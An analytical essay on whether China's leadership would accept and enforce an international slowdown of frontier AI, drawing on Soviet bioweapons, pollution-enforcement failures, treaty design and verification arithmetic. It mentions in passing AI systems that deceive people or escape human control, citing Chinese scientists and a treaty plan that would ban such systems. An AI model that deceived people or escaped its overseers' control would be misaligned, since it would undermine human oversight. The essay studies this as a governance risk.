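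The Soviet leaders of 1971 did not expect their biological weapons to escape their control. Smallpox can spread back to the country that releases it, but Soviet planners meant it for distant targets. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed ordinary citizens without threatening the leadership, and production continued elsewhere. A ruler may therefore need to believe that a danger threatens him personally before he changes course. If an accident in a secret AI project hurt only other people, he might tighten secrecy instead of halting the project.

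### A ruler's own reasons for caution

An autocrat stays in power by making sure that nobody else becomes strong enough to remove him. An AI system that nobody could control might become strong enough to do so, and he could not imprison it or win its loyalty with a government post. He also has more to lose than most elected leaders, who expect to leave office and live safely afterwards. If he understands the risk, he might be more cautious about superintelligence than an elected leader would be.

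Some Chinese statements fit this argument. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference discusses an essay that the Communist Party's main theory journal published the day before. Taken at face value, the essay suggests that the party is adopting a broad definition of human control over AI that includes preserving human judgement and power, while Western debate concentrates more on extinction. Because the party allows no rivals, preserving human power presumably means keeping the party in power.

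In mid-November the journal *Qiushi* went further, publishing an article that warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to what people expect and threaten human survival, according to the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view.

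### What the same technology offers him

AI that stayed under a ruler's control could also keep him in power. Carlsmith worries that if democracies hold back, authoritarian countries might catch up and, in the extreme case, gain permanent military and economic dominance. At home, a ruler depends on soldiers, police and informers, who may refuse an order. If machines could do more of their work, he would need fewer people. Personalist rulers may seek nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

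AI might also give a ruler better information than his officials do. Gorbachev had to rely on the managers of the biological weapons programme to tell him about it. A ruler whose AI systems read every ministry's files might detect when such managers mislead him. Biological weapons offered Brezhnev no comparable benefit, so a ruler may be more tempted to cheat on an agreement to limit AI.

A ruler can dread an AI that nobody controls and still race to build advanced AI if he thinks his own engineers can control it. The prospects for an agreement therefore depend on whether he believes that the most capable systems would escape his control as readily as anyone else's. Chinese companies may not be warning their government of this risk. The blogger's impression is that they expect AI to match people but have thought much less about AI that far surpasses them. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants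 its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea".

A ruler's age may also make him impatient. Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument about people who care only about their own survival and expect safe superintelligence to extend their lives. They might die during any year of delay, so delay helps them only if it makes superintelligence safer quickly enough. If the risk from superintelligence is 50%, a year's delay is worthwhile for the average person, who has a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, if it cuts that risk by about 0.4 percentage points. A man of 73 has roughly a 3% chance of dying within a year, so he would need a cut of about 1.5 points. At 80, his chance of dying would be roughly 6%, and he would need a cut of about 3 points.

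Xi is 73 and Donald Trump is 80, so this consideration applies to democracies as well as autocracies. But an autocrat can stay in power into old age, with fewer colleagues who might object that the country's interest differs from his own. In September 2025 a live microphone in Beijing picked up Xi telling Vladimir Putin that some people predict lifespans of 150 this century, though this is very weak evidence about his AI policy.

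### What Chinese officials and advisers say about limits

Xi himself has called for control and cooperation on AI but not for slower development. At the White House in September, he said that China and the United States had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete. According to Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), he wanted the two countries to use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", though verifying an agreement would require some guarding.

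Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. "Development is paramount," he said (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He argued that rules should make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

Other Chinese experts suspect that Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published in the same newspaper two days earlier, quotes an expert who said that no winner of the AI race could escape its risks. The expert was arguing for cooperation, not for a pause. If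 Chinese leaders believed that no winner could escape the risk of extinction, they would be in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

A few prominent scientists favour going slower. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences put safety ahead of speed in an interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), under the headline "Better slow than sorry". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI, Scher's institute, was looking for encouraging statements, so its collection cannot show how common such views are.

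The leadership therefore hears both sides. The Straits Times reported in 2026, in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers, including AI that escapes human control. When state media print an interview like Zeng's, we can infer that the censors tolerate the opinion, but not that Xi shares it. Public statements are also a poor guide to secret intentions, since Soviet diplomats spoke warmly of the Biological Weapons Convention for years. The Chinese statements still have some value because they are not uniformly agreeable, and a government that planned to sign a slowdown agreement and cheat might sound keener on one.

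China's interest in a pause may also change with its position in the race. By July, Chinese models were performing almost as well as American ones, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down will China follow suit* (2026). But China remains behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could still buy because they were trying to build their own, AsiaOne reported. A government that depends on foreign chips has reason to value a freeze and to fear sanctions. Both reasons weaken once it can make enough good chips at home, even if the leader who signed the agreement is still in power.

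### How firmly Beijing controls its companies

The best-known evidence that Beijing can command its technology companies is Ant Group, a financial company controlled by the billionaire Jack Ma. In October 2020 Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November, two days before Ant's shares were due to start trading, the regulators halted its initial public offering, which would have raised at least $34 billion, more than any before it. Xi reportedly made the decision himself.

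Ma largely disappeared from public view for months, and regulators put pressure on the rest of the industry. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba, the online retailer he co-founded, about $2.8 billion. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi's app, days after Didi listed its shares in New York. No American president could have done all this so quickly to companies of that size, and none of the companies openly resisted.

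China also regulates AI directly. Since August 2023, a company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to register it with the government and pass a security assessment. Companies had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024. The government can therefore see who offers chatbots in China and keep a model off the market, powers that many democracies lack.

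But the rules were not designed to limit capability. They exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and the most dangerous research would take place on those systems. The assessments check closely for forbidden content, especially political content. A developer can obey every rule about what its chatbot may tell users and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow.

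Regulators had let Ant grow for years and had approved its share sale before halting it. They acted when the party leadership wanted them to, so although the case is good evidence of Xi's power, it is little evidence that Chinese agencies apply rules consistently when he is not paying attention. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly points out that the state puts pressure on Chinese companies but does not fully control them.

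### Where orders weaken on the way down

Between 2013 and 2017 China's central government ran a national plan to reduce air pollution. Officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected local factories by under-reporting emissions, disabling monitors and delaying enforcement. They had reason to do this because their superiors rewarded them for economic growth, and many of these officials had close ties to local businesses.

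Matters improved when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, who bypassed the local authorities, but some cheating continued. In 2018 a court convicted 16 people of tampering with air monitors in Linfen about a hundred times over the previous year, after the central inspections had begun. For years the central government failed to get accurate figures, even though it wanted them and had the legal power to demand them.

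AI laboratories and data centres could present the same problem as these factories. Officials in Anhui province back the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and the poorer province of Guizhou has built much of its growth on data centres. If Beijing agreed to cap computing power, local leaders would be under pressure to overlook a few unregistered data centres. A foreign intelligence service that found one might conclude that Beijing was cheating, even if Beijing did not know about it.

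The two main AI regulators, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology, usually enforce rules in campaigns. They act in bursts when the party leadership signals that an issue matters, and ease off when its attention moves elsewhere. Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* (2025) calls this enforcement "selective and uneven". Campaigns could work well for an emergency stop lasting a few weeks, but a slowdown would need the leadership's attention for years, even when nothing alarming was happening.

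The pollution case is a reason not to assume that people will obey an order because a powerful ruler gave it. The argument that autocrats are reliable partners depends on that assumption. But the case does not show that a Chinese ruler would fail to enforce an AI agreement. Frontier AI involves far fewer sites than smoke from factories and power stations, and the leadership would probably care more about it. Local officials in democracies also protect local employers.

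### A treaty plan that assumes independent regulators

These weaknesses matter for *A Narrow Path*, a treaty plan from the campaign group ControlAI. The plan begins with a 20-year ban on building superintelligence. It would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape the computers they run on, and would require developers to show that their models behave predictably. Anyone training a model above a certain size would need a licence. National regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" would enforce these rules. They could shut down training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, break up companies.

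China has no regulator like that, and the party is unlikely to create one. A Chinese agency that found a favoured laboratory breaking the rules would face pressure from the ministries, the local government and the company. It might start by overlooking one under-reported training run, and a year later have so much to hide that it could not report anything.

Companies could also avoid the licensing threshold. A laboratory might train several smaller models, each below the limit, and then combine them into a more capable system. It might buy unrecorded smuggled chips, or use more computing power to run a model than to train it. Western companies could do the same, but *A Narrow Path* relies partly on companies' own oversight committees, which tend to be weaker in China. In 2023 Google suspended the shopping app Pinduoduo after finding malware in versions downloaded outside Google's store. The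 company denied that its app was malicious, but nobody inside it had publicly raised concerns.

An AI agreement with China might work better if it required regulators to be competent, open and subject to outside checks, but not independent of the party. China's civil nuclear industry is one model. The National Nuclear Safety Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority both belong to party-led ministries, yet they have built a fairly good safety record and work with IAEA inspectors. An AI agreement could supply local officials with equipment and training, which would also give outsiders an acceptable reason to monitor them. The party committees already inside many companies could check compliance from within. China could also receive benefits for as long as it complied, such as access to advanced chips or a leading role in joint safety research.

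The nuclear model would improve supervision of companies, but it leaves out the state's own military work, which is where the Soviet problem began. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China and the United States as nuclear-armed states, so the IAEA may inspect only the civil sites they offer. China has little reason to cheat at an ordinary power station, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the places where its government had most to gain from cheating.

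Party committees have a similar limitation. A party official inside every laboratory could quickly tell Xi if a company broke the rules. The same official could equally help the company hide work that Xi wanted to continue, as the KGB departments inside Soviet institutes did.

### Restraining companies and restraining the state

Restraining a company usually increases a ruler's power, because a rich company with its own technology might become a rival. Restraining the army or the security services may reduce his power, because he relies on them to stay in office, and they would probably run any secret AI project. Xi gained from humbling Jack Ma, so that episode is weak evidence of whether he would deny his generals a weapon they wanted.

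Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a government that outlaws dangerous AI research, and sincerely tries to enforce the law, could deter most of it within its borders. He is much less optimistic about an agreement between rivals, because each government can hardly rule out that the other has approved a secret project. Better domestic enforcement does not solve that problem, since a government that approved such a project would order its enforcement agency to leave it alone.

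Xi has shown that he can remove generals. Since 2023 he has purged many senior officers, including two former defence ministers and He Weidong, one of the two generals directly below him in the military command. But the charges were mostly of corruption and disloyalty, not of building something he had forbidden. The purges also suggest that men he had promoted had misled him for years.

China's halt to nuclear testing is a better precedent for Chinese restraint. In July 1996 China carried out its 45th nuclear test and announced that it would stop, and that September it signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests. The United States had tested about a thousand times, so Chinese weapons designers were giving up a good deal of knowledge they might have wanted. As far as outsiders can tell, China has carried out no large test since. American officials accuse it of very small ones, which it denies.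 A Chinese leadership can therefore hold its weapons scientists to a limit, at least where seismometers around the world would detect a serious breach. For smaller tests that seismometers might miss, outsiders have to rely on disputed intelligence.

The only recent pledge that covers the Chinese army's use of AI is the November agreement to keep humans involved in major military action. A ruler gives up very little by making it. He doesn't want a machine to start a war without him, and he can keep the pledge while building the most powerful military AI he can.

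### Why his own regulator cannot reassure a foreigner

A regulator who answers to the ruler can still tell him which companies are breaking his rules. But a foreign government also wants to know whether the ruler himself is cheating. A Chinese regulator would probably say that China was complying even if Xi were cheating, so a foreign government couldn't rely on that assurance.

Suppose an American president in the position of Carlsmith's leader is 80% sure that China is holding back, a little short of the 84% he needs. A Chinese regulator then certifies that China is complying. If the regulator would certainly say so when it was true, and would still say so 95% of the time when it was false, the president's confidence should rise to

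0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 81%

which is not enough. An outside inspector who would miss a violation only 30% of the time could raise it to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 93%

The regulator's certificate is nearly worthless as evidence to a foreigner, because he would probably have received it whether or not it was true. This holds even if the regulator is honest and skilled and the certificate is in fact true.

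The same problem affects the body that speaks for China on AI safety abroad. The China AI Safety and Development Association, whose leaders include Yao, Zeng and the government adviser Xue Lan, is a coalition of existing institutions, not a new agency. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its leaders credibly say that they have the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Foreign scientists can learn a lot from it about Chinese thinking, but it has no power to inspect a military laboratory and would have trouble publishing anything it found in one.

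### Distrust and American reluctance

In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025), the Oxford lecturer Keegan McBride and the policy analyst Adam Thierer argue that such treaties "will never bind illiberal nations" and that the United States should accept no formal limits. They say China and others would use American restraint to catch up or race ahead, and they point out that China refused to sign even a nonbinding document on military AI.

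That refusal is weak evidence of bad faith, because a government that planned to cheat would have signed. They claim more broadly that nations break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. If so, the United States would too, which gives Chinese leaders the same reason to refuse.

Beliefs like these can be self-fulfilling. In the numerical example, both leaders would rather hold back together than race, but each races if he is less than 84% confident that the other will hold back. An American president who announces that China will obviously cheat, and races for that reason, gives Xi good grounds to race. American officials can then cite China's acceleration as proof that they were right. Carlsmith thinks each government should instead signal credibly that it is willing to do its part. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* complains that people who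 worry about dangerous AI often dismiss coordination without thinking about it first. But if Xi doubts the danger or cares mainly about winning, the situation is not a stag hunt, and American trust would only give him a lead.

In AI Frontiers, Choussat and Khoja suggest that the United States could slow its own AI companies and offer China mutual inspections. They think China would have strong reasons to agree, because mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or an AI system out of control would hurt it wherever the technology came from. If China refused, the United States would have lost part of its lead but learned something about China's willingness to limit AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a different kind of reassurance, in which the United States shows that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries. They warn that without this reassurance,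 rivals who feared American AI enough might take extreme preventive action.

For now the American government may be the greater obstacle. Before his September meeting with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted this to mean that he still opposed guardrails, whereas Xi seemed open to setting boundaries. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that a moratorium would cost the United States its advantage over China, according to Qi. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but China's short official record of the meeting gives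 little further detail.

The comparison makes Xi look somewhat better than he should. He risks little by asking for boundaries while the American president is refusing them, and nobody has yet asked him to accept a specific limit on his own laboratories. But Washington's position also prevents anyone from testing whether he would accept one.

Chinese leaders would have to worry about the American government as well as American companies. A law that slowed Anthropic and OpenAI would not by itself stop the Pentagon or an intelligence agency from continuing in a classified laboratory. If an American regulator certified that no such laboratory existed, Beijing would have reason to doubt it, because the regulator would be reporting on his own government. Even the president might not know, as Nixon apparently did not know about the CIA's toxin. Beijing could learn something from American newspapers,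 courts and Congress, which have exposed many official secrets, but it would still have good reason to ask for its own inspectors.
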